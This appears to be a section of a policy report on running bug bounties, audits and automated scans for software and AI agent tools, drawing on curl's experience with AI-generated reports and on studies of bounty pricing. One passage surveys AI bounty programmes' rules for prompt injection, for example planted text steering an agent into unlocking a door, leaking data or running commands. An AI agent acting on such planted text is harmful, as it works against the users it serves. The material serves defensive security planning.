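Published vulnerabilities have risen along with reports. stack.watch, a site that tracks CVE entries, lists 69 for curl so far in 2026, against 9 in all of 2025. In May, the project guessed that it might reach 55 by the end of the year. According to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 18 September 2026, it had published 45 by then and had at least 20 more on the way. It published 24 with a single release in October, and by mid-November Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year.

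Large vendors had similar increases in spring 2026. Stenberg lists 127 security fixes in Chrome, up from 30, and 52 or more at Apple, up from 20. These counts are for particular releases and don't give a worldwide total.

Severity scores assigned by outsiders don't help much in sorting these reports. stack.watch gives an average score of 7.6 out of 10 for curl's 2026 entries, which counts as high on the usual scale, but the curl team rated only one of the 69 as high. A programme that ranked incoming reports by outside scores would put dozens of minor flaws at the front of the queue, so its reviewers need their own severity rules.

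### Did money cause the flood?

When the curl project closed its bounty, it suspected that money was a large part of the problem, and reports did fall afterwards. But the project also switched reporting platforms on the day it stopped paying, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026 says it was too early to tell which change mattered. Some AI-written rubbish had already arrived through the new platform.

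HackerOne's data suggest that bounties alone did not cause the surge in reports to curl. Over the four quarters before curl's bounty closed, its reports rose sharply, while reports to other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed flat or fell slightly. Perhaps the reward and curl's fame together attracted people, but nobody has established why reports rose there and not at the others.

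Money was not necessary to attract reports either. In the spring of 2026, finders who could earn nothing from curl sent more reports than paid ones ever had. When a reader asked what the project had changed to get better reports, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied that it had changed nothing and the tools had improved. Finders still earned public credit for each vulnerability, and finding one in curl is something to boast about. False findings also occur without a bounty. In 2025, two companies' AI tools flagged 809 suspected problems in curl, and only about 15% led to confirmed problems, by the count in Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 17 October 2025.

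In October 2026, when the same AI tools were available to everyone, Google paid for reports and got mostly invalid ones, while curl paid nothing and got mostly accurate ones. Payment may not explain all of the difference, because the two projects may have defined a good report differently. If about 15% of curl's reports were vulnerabilities and 43% were ordinary bugs, most described a real fault, but about 85% would fail a bounty programme's test of validity. Google could have received a very similar mix and called most of it invalid.

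I think the curl case is good evidence that ending payment won't protect a popular project from overload, but weak evidence about whether payment lowers the quality of reports. It probably doesn't apply well to obscure agent tools, where finding a flaw brings little publicity and a bounty would be most of the motive for careful finders and guessers alike. A programme could test the effect of bounties cheaply by listing similar tools, offering a bounty on a random half of them, and comparing the number of reports and the share that are valid between the two halves.

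### Rules for what gets through

Intake rules determine which reports a person has to read, and some shift more work from the reviewer to the finder than others.

**Required reproduction.** The finder must supply a script that triggers the flaw. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, but according to Stenberg it now takes a prompt or two. The rule therefore no longer limits the number of reports, but it still catches invented flaws if the programme runs the script itself. Stenberg describes one false report in which the function, the crash and the debugger output were all made up.

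This rule suits agent tools well because a local MCP server usually starts with one command. A script can test a report that a server reads files outside its approved folder by placing a marker file outside the folder, starting the server in a sandbox, making the finder's tool call and checking whether the server returns the marker's contents. Reviewers then need to read only the reports that pass. Flaws that depend on the model's behaviour need a different test because the same attack may work in one run and fail in the next, as Li and Gao found with GPT-4o. For these, the rule could require, say, three successes in ten runs on a named host and model.

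**Stated project scope.** The project publishes a list of things it does not count as vulnerabilities. In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Three were limitations that curl's documentation already described, but the team still spent hours on the five. curl's disclosure policy now gives examples of problems that the project will not treat as vulnerabilities, and finders or their AI tools can check draft reports against them.

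The most useful scope rule for an agent tool would require the finder to show that somebody, such as a stranger on the internet or the author of a web page the agent reads, gains an ability they did not already have. A server whose purpose is to run commands isn't vulnerable just because it runs them. Many of the flaws that Zha and colleagues confirmed would pass this test on an open remote server but fail it on a laptop.

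Scope rules do not settle every dispute, because a finder can appeal. One reporter went to MITRE, which helps run the CVE list, to force an entry for a bug that curl considered too unlikely to matter. MITRE sided with curl in June 2026, more than four months after it first raised the case. By then, curl had explained its reasons three times.

**Reputation thresholds.** A platform could restrict reporting to people whose earlier reports were mostly valid. The sender of the false WebSocket report had a decent reputation on HackerOne, so a threshold might not have stopped that report. It would also exclude many honest people, since most people who report to curl have never reported to it before. Agent tools are decades newer than curl, so few finders will have a record in that field. Reputation works better for deciding which reports to review first than for deciding who can submit them.

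**Submission limits.** A cap on open reports per person makes each finder choose their best ones. In October 2026, after a rise in poor AI-assisted code changes, curl cut the number of proposed changes each contributor may have open to two. A personal cap does little when a hundred people with the same AI tool each send one report, many of them duplicates. A cap on the programme's total is stronger. The team of four could take 10 reports a month and close the form once it has them.

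**Attached fixes.** This rule would require the finder to include a patch. Stenberg notes that reports rarely contain one, although the fix is usually quick once the team understands the flaw. Several of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner came with patches, and some were nearly right, but most needed human work. About 200 automated test jobs check each change to curl before a person reviews it. A one-person MCP server is unlikely to have similar tests, so its maintainer would have to read the patch as carefully as the report. A patch is therefore worth a bonus or a faster answer, but requiring one would turn away people who can see a flaw but don't know the code.

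All of these rules are meant to make finders check their reports before sending them. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models this problem formally. A finder can spend time looking for more flaws or checking the ones already found. Sending an unchecked report takes the finder little effort, but the organisation pays to review it, so finders check less than the organisation would like. Common rules address this by setting the same accuracy or volume limit for everyone, although checking is easy for some finders and slow for others. The paper proposes an incentive that lets each finder choose how much to check. A deposit also uses money rather than a limit to encourage checking, and its size is easy to calculate.

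### A deposit that makes guessing unprofitable

A finder pays a refundable deposit D with each report. If the report is valid, the finder gets the deposit back along with the bounty B. If it is invalid, the programme keeps the deposit. Let p be the chance that the report is valid and c the finder's cost of producing it. The average profit per report is then:

pB − (1 − p)D − c

Guessing loses money on average when this is below zero, which means:

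D > (pB − c)/(1 − p)

If the bounty is $500 and an AI-written report costs $1 and has a 5% chance of being valid, the deposit has to exceed (25 − 1)/0.95, or about $25, to make guessing unprofitable. Without a deposit, each guess earns $24 on average, so a hundred guesses would earn the sender $2,400 and take the programme 300 hours to review.

The same formula, turned round, gives the lowest chance of success at which a report is still worth sending, which is (D + c)/(B + D). With the same $500 bounty and $1 cost, it gives these thresholds:

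| Deposit | Lowest chance of being valid that still pays |
|---|---|
| $0 | 0.2% |
| $25 | 5% |
| $100 | 17% |
| $225 | 31% |

The $225 deposit in the last row equals the cost of 3 hours of review at $75 an hour, so a finder who loses it has paid for the reviewer's time. A finder who has tested a flaw and is 60% sure of it has an expected bounty of $300, and would lose $10 on average from a $25 deposit or $90 from a $225 one. The larger deposit therefore cuts a careful finder's expected reward by 30%, compared with about 3% for the smaller one.

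Better AI tools raise the deposit needed to deter guessing, because guesses are more likely to be right. At a 15% chance of being right, the valid share at curl in April, guessing is profitable until the deposit passes $87. To be fair, reviewers would probably want to refund a finder who reported a real bug that fell short of a vulnerability. If 43% of reports are like that, only 42% would forfeit their deposits, and the deposit would have to exceed $176 ($74 ÷ 0.42). Raising the bounty tenfold would also require a deposit about ten times as large.

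The formula assumes that finders know their chances and care only about the average outcome. Some will overrate their reports and pay anyway, but their payments will cover part of the review. The formula also ignores rewards other than money. A finder who values public credit for a vulnerability at $300 acts as if the bounty were $300 higher, and the flood of unpaid reports to curl suggests that such finders are common for well-known software.

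### Whom a deposit shuts out

The curl project considered an entry fee in January 2026 and rejected it. It expected trouble with international payments and disputed charges, and it thought a fee would keep out some people with real findings. A refundable deposit is fairer than a fee but has the same practical problems.

For some students and finders in poor countries, a $25 deposit is several days' income, and the wait for a refund can matter as much as the risk of losing the money. Others have no card that works abroad, live under sanctions that block the payment, or have good reasons to stay anonymous. A deposit also puts off users who stumble on a flaw and want to report it but don't want a reward. They will probably give up or post the flaw in public. The deposit would not be worth losing these reports, because they describe problems that real users met.

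A programme can avoid most of this harm by requiring a deposit only from finders who want a bounty, and running a separate channel with no deposit or bounty for everyone else. It can also waive the deposit for a finder's first report, or for anyone who has already submitted a few valid reports. A programme that keeps forfeited deposits profits from rejecting reports, which gives finders a reason to distrust its decisions. It should withhold a deposit only when the reproduction fails or the report falls under a published exclusion, allow an appeal, and give forfeited deposits to someone outside the programme.

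The free channel also needs a limit, since curl's flood of reports came through an unpaid channel. The team of four could share the 10 monthly places between both channels, stop accepting new reports when the backlog passes 13, and start again when it drops below 5.

People need a way to report severe flaws even when the submission form is closed. On 15 September 2026, curl received a report of a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived in early July, nobody would have read it for a month. An agent-tool programme can always keep one channel open for flaws that let a stranger run commands or read private data, and accept a report there only after its reproduction has passed the automatic check.

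## Set the price and scope of bug bounties

Once a bug bounty programme knows how many reports it can review, it has to decide which flaws to pay for and how much. Higher rewards are worth offering only if they bring in valid reports that would not have come anyway. The best evidence on this comes from Google, which roughly tripled its top rewards in July 2024.

### What happened when Google raised its rewards

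Google's main bounty covers its own websites and services. Until July 2024 it paid at most $31,337 for one flaw, and its rewards had barely changed since 2013. Google then raised the maximum to $101,010, for flaws that let an attacker run code on its servers. Rewards for the least important products stayed about the same.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compares the reports from before and after the change. The data run from January 2023 to December 2024 and contain 957 confirmed vulnerabilities from 487 people, excluding duplicates and anything found through Google's grants or live events. The main study ends in 2024 because AI tools for finding bugs spread and other companies raised their rewards in 2025, and either could have changed the number of reports.

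Google received 35.4 vulnerabilities a month before the raise and 48.3 after it, an increase of 37%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but something other than the reward might have caused it. The team therefore fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between the lines at July. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that the monthly count would have continued smoothly through July without the raise. The gap was 10 vulnerabilities a month, but its 95% interval ran from −8 to 28, so the raise may have had no immediate effect on the total. A slow effect is also possible, since a serious flaw can take months to find, but a test for a change in slope found no clear change either.

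The evidence is stronger for the most valuable flaws. Top-tier vulnerabilities, which could have global impact, rose by three a month, and the gap at July was 2.3 a month (p = 0.028). High-merit reports, which Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good, rose by 3.2 a month, and the gap was borderline significant (p = 0.067). Flaws of high or critical severity rose by 5.5 a month, but the gap test was inconclusive (p = 0.418).

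For comparison, the team used two Google programmes whose posted rewards did not change, one for the abuse of Google's services and one for its open-source software. In total, 199 people reported 367 vulnerabilities to the two programmes. The monthly total rose by 11%, with no significant rise in any type of flaw. This fits the idea that the reward mattered, but the comparison is weak because the two programmes are small and cover different software.

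Two other changes make the result harder to interpret. In October 2024 Google moved its cloud products, the source of about 40% of reports, into a separate bounty with similar rewards, and the publicity may have attracted finders. With all cloud flaws excluded, the total no longer rose, but the numbers of top-tier and high-merit flaws still did. Google also redrew its reward table when it raised rewards, going from four groups of products to five. If reviewers had sorted some earlier reports differently, part of the jump in the top tier could come from reclassification.

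I think the raise changed what people looked for more than how much they found. The share of reports about Google's ordinary products fell by half.

### Why the elasticities are so uncertain

Economists measure how strongly reports respond to rewards with an elasticity, the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in reward. For high-severity flaws, reports rose by 55% and the average payment by 230%, which gives an elasticity of 0.24. If the elasticity were 1, doubling the reward would double the reports.

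| Type of vulnerability | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High severity or above | 9.9 | 15.3 | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Top tier | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The top-tier counts and payment rise are back-calculated from the paper's other figures, which imply about six top-tier vulnerabilities in the 18 months before the raise and 20 in the six months after. The team estimated its intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the same data at random and recalculates the result. A sample may easily contain three early top-tier flaws, or ten, instead of six. Halving the starting number roughly doubles the percentage rise, so the top tier's interval is very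 wide. High-merit reports have the same problem to a lesser degree, with 27 before the raise and 28 after.

The payment changes in these calculations are also unreliable. In the two comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% although the posted rewards stayed the same. An average payment depends on which flaws people find, so part of the measured price change in any of these elasticities is a change in the mix of flaws.

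A funder can safely conclude that Google got more of its most valuable reports. But the 7.24 figure is too uncertain to use in a budget, and a funder should not expect a 10% raise in rewards to bring in 72% more top-tier flaws.

### The price of one more vulnerability

A raise costs more per additional flaw than the average payment. Google paid about $22,600 a month for high-severity flaws before its raise (9.88 × $2,291.80) and about $115,900 a month afterwards (15.33 × $7,558.48). The additional 5.45 flaws a month therefore cost about $93,200, or about $17,100 each, more than twice the new average payment.

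The difference arises because a raise also goes to finders who would have reported anyway. If Y₀ and Y₁ are the monthly numbers before and after the raise, and R₀ and R₁ are the average payments, the price of one extra flaw is:

R₁ + Y₀(R₁ − R₀)/(Y₁ − Y₀)

For Google, an extra high-severity flaw costs about $17,100, made up of $7,558 for that flaw and $9,548 in higher pay for flaws it was already getting. The same calculation gives about $11,500 for an extra flaw of any kind and $16,800 for an extra high-merit report. The extra high-severity flaw would cost about $36,000 at the low end of the interval for the high-severity elasticity and $11,500 at the high end. These figures assume that the raise caused the whole increase in reports, and they leave out the reviewers' time.

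If nobody reports flaws in a small agent tool today, Y₀ is zero, the second term of the formula disappears, and each extra flaw costs only its own bounty. Google's $17,100 is the cost of raising a reward that already attracted reports, so it is a poor guide to the first bounty on a neglected MCP server. It does suggest that a programme should raise rewards only for the kinds of flaw it rarely receives.

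### Who responds to the money

The number of first-time reporters each month stayed about level after the raise, and most newcomers never find a product bug. But a small group of newcomers after July 2024 found far more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had, and none of them had moved over from another Google programme. Established finders also accounted for a larger share of top-tier and high-merit flaws than before.

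Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of finder. Professionals treat bug hunting as a main source of income and choose programs that pay well. Incidental finders, who are the majority, notice a flaw while using a product or look for one as a hobby. Once a bounty is large enough to make writing the report worthwhile, raising it further hardly affects them. This interpretation matches the numbers, but the study did not observe anyone's motives.

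Reputation and job prospects also motivate finders. Some programmes on HackerOne pay nothing and rely on finders wanting a reputation, and finding a rare flaw can make a career. Uber has used its bounty to pick people to hire. According to *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), job offers can backfire because finders who don't expect one may lose interest. An agent-tool programme can offer little fame, but it can publish a finder's record across all the tools it covers, which would be worth more than credit from any single tool.

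### Why finds dry up

A bug bounty turns up vulnerabilities fastest in its first weeks. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne up to February 2016 and found that the discovery rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. By that curve, the weekly rate after a year is about a fifth of the rate in week one.

Part of the reason is that each person runs out of ideas. For one finder in one programme, the chance of reaching the kth find fell as k^−1.85, while the total reward grew as k^1.40. Their product, the expected payoff, falls as k^−0.45, so at the tenth find it is about 35% of its value at the first. Across all programmes together, the payoff rose slightly with each find, as k^0.19. Finders can therefore expect to earn more by switching to another programme than by continuing to search the same one.

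New programmes seem to draw people away from old ones. In the team's simplest model, each new launch in a month was associated with 1.2 fewer reports at each existing programme. The drop was smaller for older programmes, contrary to the team's prediction. This is a correlation from a period when bounties were new and finders worked by hand, but Google's later data look similar. Its top-tier and high-merit reports tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because people had already found the easier bugs.

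Adding people to a bounty programme helps more than getting more effort from those already in it. Doubling the number of finders in a programme was associated with 2.14 times as many finds (2^1.10). The paper recommends recruiting new finders over trying to retain successful ones, and temporarily raising rewards when a major update introduces new code.

### What a find is worth

Some security researchers have argued against searching for flaws at all, because a vulnerability that no attacker would have found does no harm if it stays hidden, and a patch may draw attention to it. This argument works only if two people rarely find the same flaw.

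Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, counted how often a different person independently reported a flaw that was already on file. They used 25,358 security reports for Chromium, the open-source base of the Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. In the versions that ordinary users run, 8.6% of Chromium flaws and 9.3% of Firefox flaws were rediscovered. In development versions, the figures were 4.3% and 12.4%. Rediscoveries clustered in the first few days after a report, which suggests that a limited pool of flaws is easy to find and the rest can stay hidden for a long time.

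These rates give a rough test of whether a bounty is worth its price. If an attacker has a 9% chance of finding the flaw before someone fixes it, paying $17,100 is worthwhile only when the flaw would do at least $190,000 of damage. For a server with forty users, that is $4,750 per user. A loss of that size might be a reasonable estimate for firms that connect the server to their customer records, but hardly for hobbyists.

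The 9% is probably too low for agent tools. It includes only honest finders who reported the flaw before the browser's makers released a patch, which took 74 to 81 days on average. Many agent tools never get a patch. At a constant 9% every 80 days, the chance would reach about 58% over two years. The clustering would make it rise more slowly, but AI tools would speed it up, because two people who run the same scanner tend to find the same flaws.

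The study also found that every Chromium flaw attackers had exploited affected the version in general use, compared with 79% of outside reports. This pattern is tentative because there were only 37 exploited flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox, but it supports paying more for flaws in the release that users install. Outsiders also reported different types of flaws from the browsers' own staff, so a bounty finds flaws that a review by one team would miss.

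### Which bounties cover agent tools

Several companies now pay for reports of flaws in AI agents. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March whose scope includes "Agentic Risks including MCP". Mozilla's generative AI programme, 0DIN, began accepting agent flaws the same month, and *0DIN Expands* (Eddings, 2026) invited work on MCP attacks and tool poisoning. Google's separate AI programme covers cases such as planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door, according to OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. GitHub's bounty covers its MCP server.

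| Programme | What it covers | Reward | When prompt injection counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own agents | The announcement gives no amounts | The attack works at least 50% of the time and causes harm |
| 0DIN | Named commercial agents, such as Cursor and Copilot | $1,000 to $15,000 | The agent reads, changes or runs something it should not |
| Google's AI programme | Google's AI products | Up to $30,000 | Planted text causes a harmful action or a leak |
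| GitHub | GitHub's MCP server and Copilot | Up to $10,000 for the public, $30,000 or more for invited finders | A change takes effect without the usual confirmation |

0DIN's *Program Scope* sets bounties by what the attacker achieves. Making an agent disclose private data earns $1,000 to $5,000, changing data earns $2,500 to $7,500, and running commands earns $5,000 to $15,000. Attacks that need no action from the victim earn the most. An attack that works only if the victim pastes a prompt into the agent earns nothing.

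These programmes all separate prompt injection, in which someone else's text steers a victim's agent, from jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its own rules. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks are excluded because they usually affect only the user's own session, and because it is hard to tell when two are the same, which is necessary for paying only the first reporter. Microsoft similarly excludes prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker. A programme for agent tools can copy this distinction.

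OpenAI's 50% threshold is harder to defend. An attack that works 30% of the time doesn't meet it, but an attacker who can try ten times has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A test of ten runs is also noisy, since an attack that works half the time would succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of tests. A lower threshold, such as the three in ten suggested earlier, is better for attacks that take little effort and can be repeated. A 50% rule makes more sense where the attacker gets one chance.

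None of these programmes offers to pay for an ordinary flaw in a third-party MCP server or skill. A report of a poisoned community tool might qualify if the tool hijacks one of the listed agents, but the bounty then goes towards fixing the agent, and the tool stays as it was. The studies of bounty prices covered Google, large firms on HackerOne and two browsers, and there seem to be no published measurements of bounties on community agent tools. Any bounty set for flaws in these tools is therefore a guess that the programme has to test.

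### Prices are falling for easy finds

Wang and colleagues measured finders who worked mostly by hand, and companies have since changed what they pay. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub cut public rewards by at least half from 27 July. Public finders now receive a fixed $10,000 for a critical flaw, which previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more. GitHub (2026) pays invited finders $1,000 for a low-severity flaw, $7,500 for a medium one, $20,000 for a high one and at least $30,000 for a critical one. It invites finders based on the quality of their earlier reports.

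Google moved in the same direction. Finders noticed that some Chrome rewards had fallen by 90%, according to SecurityWeek, though a complete attack on the browser still earns up to $250,000. Google nevertheless expected to pay more in 2026 than the record $17.1 million it paid in 2025. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* adds that Google now prioritizes flaws that AI tools have trouble finding.

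Nobody has yet measured how these cuts affected the number of good reports, but the reasoning behind them is sound. When a scan costs a few dollars, dozens of people will send the same finding, so a high reward mostly pays for speed. GitHub's two tiers also fit the split between professionals and incidental finders, since they reserve high rewards for the professionals, who respond to them.

### Who would post a bounty for a hobbyist's server

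Bounty money would have to come from a registry, a foundation, a public funder, or a company that runs the tool in its AI application and takes the blame when the tool leaks data. Neither the server's author nor any single firm that uses the server has enough reason to pay.

The closest precedent is the Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne had run since 2013 and which paid people who found vulnerabilities in curl. They reported a flaw to the project first and could apply for a reward only after the maintainers had fixed it and published an advisory. The finder got 80% of the reward and the project 20%. The program paused in March because, according to HackerOne (2026), AI had made finding vulnerabilities so much faster that projects could no longer keep up with fixing them. Projects that depended on the fund immediately lost their bounties. Node.js had taken part since 2016 and has no budget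 of its own to continue paying bounties, though it still accepts reports, according to its post *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

A pool for agent tools should therefore have a year's funding before it opens and promise to handle no more reports than its reviewers can process. If the team from the previous section takes 10 reports a month and the top reward is $2,000, the pool owes at most $20,000 a month, however many people submit.

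**What to offer.** A professional will look at a tool only if the bounty covers the cost of the search, including the searches that find nothing. Let s be the cost of searching one tool, q the chance that the search finds a valid flaw, w the cost of confirming it and writing it up, and d the chance that somebody else reports it first. The lowest worthwhile bounty is then:

B = (s/q + w)/(1 − d)

Suppose an AI scan costs $5 a server, 7.6% of servers have a serious flaw that it can detect (Kraishan's corrected rate), the write-up takes two hours at $60 an hour, and 10% of finds are duplicates. The bounty then needs to be about $206 to cover the finder's costs. If the search instead takes ten hours of skilled work per server and one server in twenty has a flaw, the bounty needs to be about $13,500. No bounty pool could pay the second price across thousands of tools, and at the first price the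 programme might as well run the $5 scan itself. Bounties suit the cases in between, where a scan flags a possible flaw and a person has to work out whether it matters.

A bounty for people who find a flaw by accident doesn't need to cover time spent searching. Paying them $120 for two hours of writing up the flaw would be enough, and many would accept thanks instead.

**Letting the price rise.** Maillart and colleagues describe a way for a programme to find the right price, proposed by the researcher Andy Ozment. The reward starts low, rises steadily until someone reports a flaw, and goes only to that person. For example, it might start at $200, rise by $50 a week to a cap of $2,000 after 36 weeks, and return to $200 after each valid report. Finders who wait for a better price risk losing the reward to someone else. This works only if several people are looking, since a lone finder can safely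 wait for the cap. Flaws also stay open while the price rises, so the method is best for moderate ones. For a flaw that lets a stranger run commands, the programme should offer the full reward from the start. The deposit from the previous section would have to rise with the price, to about $104 at the cap.

**Planted flaws.** Only Google employees can change the Google code that finders attack, but anyone can publish an agent tool. An author can therefore write a flaw into a server, have a friend report it, and share the bounty. Paying the maintainer for the fix makes the fraud more profitable. A programme can protect itself by covering only tools it has chosen, paying only for flaws in code written before the tool was admitted, and capping yearly payouts per tool. Excluding newer code leaves out flaws introduced by updates, so the programme could relax that rule for maintainers with a long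 public record.

**Time-limited contests.** People find bugs fastest just after a bounty launches, so a short bounty on each of many tools should do better than a permanent one on a few. If discoveries follow Maillart's curve exactly, the first four weeks give 21% of a year's finds ((4/52)^0.6). Thirteen four-week contests on thirteen similar tools would then produce about 2.8 times as many finds as a year-long bounty on one. This estimate is generous because it assumes that every contest draws an equally large crowd, but the thirteenth obscure server will attract less interest than the first. Bundling ten related tools into each contest, such as all the popular mail servers, would help because finders can reuse what they learn.

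Google runs live events of this kind for selected researchers. VPN Central's *Google bug bounty payouts hit record $17 million in 2025* lists four, each with 70 to 130 reports and an average payout of roughly $4,900 to $12,300 per report. At 3 hours a report, one such event would need 210 to 390 hours of review, or five to ten months of work for the team of four. A contest needs reviewers booked in advance and a limit on entries, but it ends on a known date and reviewers can clear the queue.

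**Timing of payment.** The Internet Bug Bounty paid only after a fix, which avoided paying for reports that led nowhere but made the finder's income depend on the maintainer. If maintainers fix only 20% of confirmed flaws, an $800 share is worth $160 on average, and finders will avoid tools whose authors are slow to answer. The rule does little harm in a programme that has already checked that the maintainer is responsive. Even so, paying half on confirmation and half when the advisory appears would raise the finder's average to $480 at that 20% fix rate, and would still give finders a reason to help with the patch and keep the flaw private until the patch is out.

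The maintainer's share was too small. The project got $200 of a $1,000 reward, while a patch and an advisory take about five hours, worth $375 at the $75 hourly rate used earlier. A fixed fee for the repair fits the work better than a percentage of the reward, because a flaw that earns a small reward can take a long time to fix.

Some programmes ask finders to supply the fix. Google offers extra money for proposed patches in its other bounties. In March 2026 its open-source bounty also began to require stronger proof for some projects, such as an automated reproduction or a patch the project had already accepted (CSO Online, 2026). Seven months later it froze new product reports, and Markovic notes that the reward table now lists no amount for them in any of its four project tiers. The rule covered only some tiers, so the freeze does not show that requiring proof fails to keep out bad reports.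 A programme for agent tools should require such proof for every paid report from the first day, and keep the unpaid channel open for people who can show the problem but cannot fix it.

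## Order audits and automated scans

Bounty finders choose which code to read, so a programme that needs a particular tool checked has to commission an audit. Automated scans cover thousands of tools cheaply, but someone has to check what they flag.

### What the money buys

Suppose a server lets an agent make payments, and a $2,000 bounty on it has brought in no reports for six months. The server may be secure, or nobody may have looked. Even if an audit finds nothing, the programme gets a document listing the version the reviewers read, the attacks they tried and the parts they left out.

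Auditors have less reason to search thoroughly than bounty hunters do, because they earn the same for a quick skim. Buyers mostly rely on reputation and competition to ensure careful work. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a nonprofit that arranges audits of open-source projects, has vetted firms bid against each other for each job, and it credits the bidding with saving its projects thousands of dollars a year. Bidding doesn't control how much effort the reviewers make, but a buyer can measure that by giving them a private copy of the tool with, say, five known flaws planted in it. If they report only one of the five, a lack of findings in the rest of the code is very weak evidence that it is secure.

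An audit also takes work off the maintainer. OSTIF's engagements include scoping, testing, help with fixes, a written report, and mediation when auditors and maintainers disagree about a flaw's severity. The parties revise the report until everyone accepts it, so a funder should ask for the auditors' original severity ratings.

### Audit prices and results

OSTIF says its average engagement costs about $74,000 and each bug fix or new testing tool costs $6,592 on average, or about 11 fixes and tools per engagement. More recent figures are higher. OSTIF spent $2.8 million on auditing and administration in 2025 (OSTIF, 2026), and its *2025 Annual Report* counts 231 findings with security impact, or roughly $12,100 each. Some of that money probably went to unfinished audits, but the "few thousand dollars" per vulnerability that OSTIF (2025) advertised looks low.

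Serious flaws cost more. OSTIF's *2025 CNCF Managed Audit Program Report* (2026) covers five years of audits for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after Kubernetes and other software for running cloud services. The auditors found 131 critical or high-severity issues, all since fixed, and 404 lesser ones. If the serious issues came from the 33 mature projects in the report, each project had about four. At $74,000 an audit, each serious issue cost about $18,600. Google paid a similar amount, $17,100, for each extra high-severity flaw, but the audit price also includes checking the findings and helping with repairs, which the bounty price does not.

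Few agent tools could get an audit at these prices. According to OSTIF, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency provided about $777,000 over 2023 and 2024, and the Linux Foundation provides about $500,000 a year. Together, this money could pay for about twelve audits a year at the average price, mostly for software as widely used as curl and Kubernetes. By comparison, the official MCP registry lists over 21,000 servers.

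A typical MCP server is far smaller than Kubernetes and should cost far less to audit. Suppose one reviewer spends a week on it at $150 an hour, or $6,000. If the programme picked servers at random, and 7.6% had a serious flaw, it would pay about $79,000 per flaw. Auditors would find some flaws that Kraishan's scanner missed, so the true cost would be lower, perhaps much lower. Even so, audits are probably best saved for tools where a flaw would do great harm.

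### When an audit is the better buy

A bounty that attracts finders is usually cheaper per flaw than an audit. It costs B + h/v for each valid report, where B is the reward, h is the cost of reviewing one report and v is the share of reports that are valid. With a $1,000 reward, $225 of review per report and 15% of reports valid, each valid flaw costs $2,500. A $6,000 audit would have to find at least three flaws to cost less per flaw, which is a lot for a small server.

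The formula doesn't apply when nobody responds to the bounty, so an audit is the better buy for an obscure tool with sensitive permissions, such as a payments server that only forty firms use. Audits suit maintainers who can't sort through many reports. An audit also removes the temptation to plant a flaw and sell it, because the auditors' fee doesn't rise with the number of flaws.

Bounties work better than audits for popular tools and for flaws that depend on unusual combinations of tools and hosts, which an auditor with a fixed scope may never try. They also continue after an audit ends. OSTIF argues that bounties don't guarantee quality and flood maintainers with worthless reports. OSTIF sells audits, so it has an interest in this argument, but curl's experience supports its point about maintainers' time.

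A programme that wants both audits and a bounty should start with an automated scan, then audit the riskiest tools, then open the bounty. If the bounty comes first, the programme will pay $1,000 each for flaws that a $5 scan would have found.

### From a raw finding to a private report

A scan that maintainers can use has about six steps. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* describes most of them in the company's scanning system, code-named MDASH.

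1. **Candidate findings.** Software indexes the code, works out where an attacker could send input, and passes each code path to AI agents. They return suspected flaws with supporting evidence.
2. **A second system.** Other agents, some running on different models, produce arguments for and against each suspicion. They concentrate on whether an attacker could reach the faulty code at all.
3. **Reproduction.** The system builds an input that should trigger the flaw and runs it.
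4. **Removal of duplicates.** The system groups findings that a single patch would fix. Microsoft does this before reproduction as well, which avoids proving the same flaw twice.
5. **Human review.** A researcher confirms the flaw, corrects its severity and drafts a fix.
6. **Private report.** The maintainer receives the evidence and the fix through a channel that attackers can't read.

Microsoft tested the automated steps on a private driver with 21 planted flaws. MDASH found all of them and raised no false alarms. On older versions of two Windows components, it found 27 of 28 known flaws in one and all seven in the other. Microsoft ran these tests on its own product, but no model could have seen the private driver's flaws in training.

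The results may not carry over well to agent tools. Windows components are written in languages where a memory error can crash the program, and a crash easily proves the flaw. A server that reads a file outside its approved folder runs normally and returns the wrong file, so both the system and any human checking it need to be told what counts as a breach. Microsoft had to write a special extension to prove flaws in one of the two components, because triggering them required a carefully built log file. An equivalent for MCP, written once for the whole registry, would apply the marker-file test from the intake rules to every tool on a server.

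### A sweep of 19,000 MCP repositories

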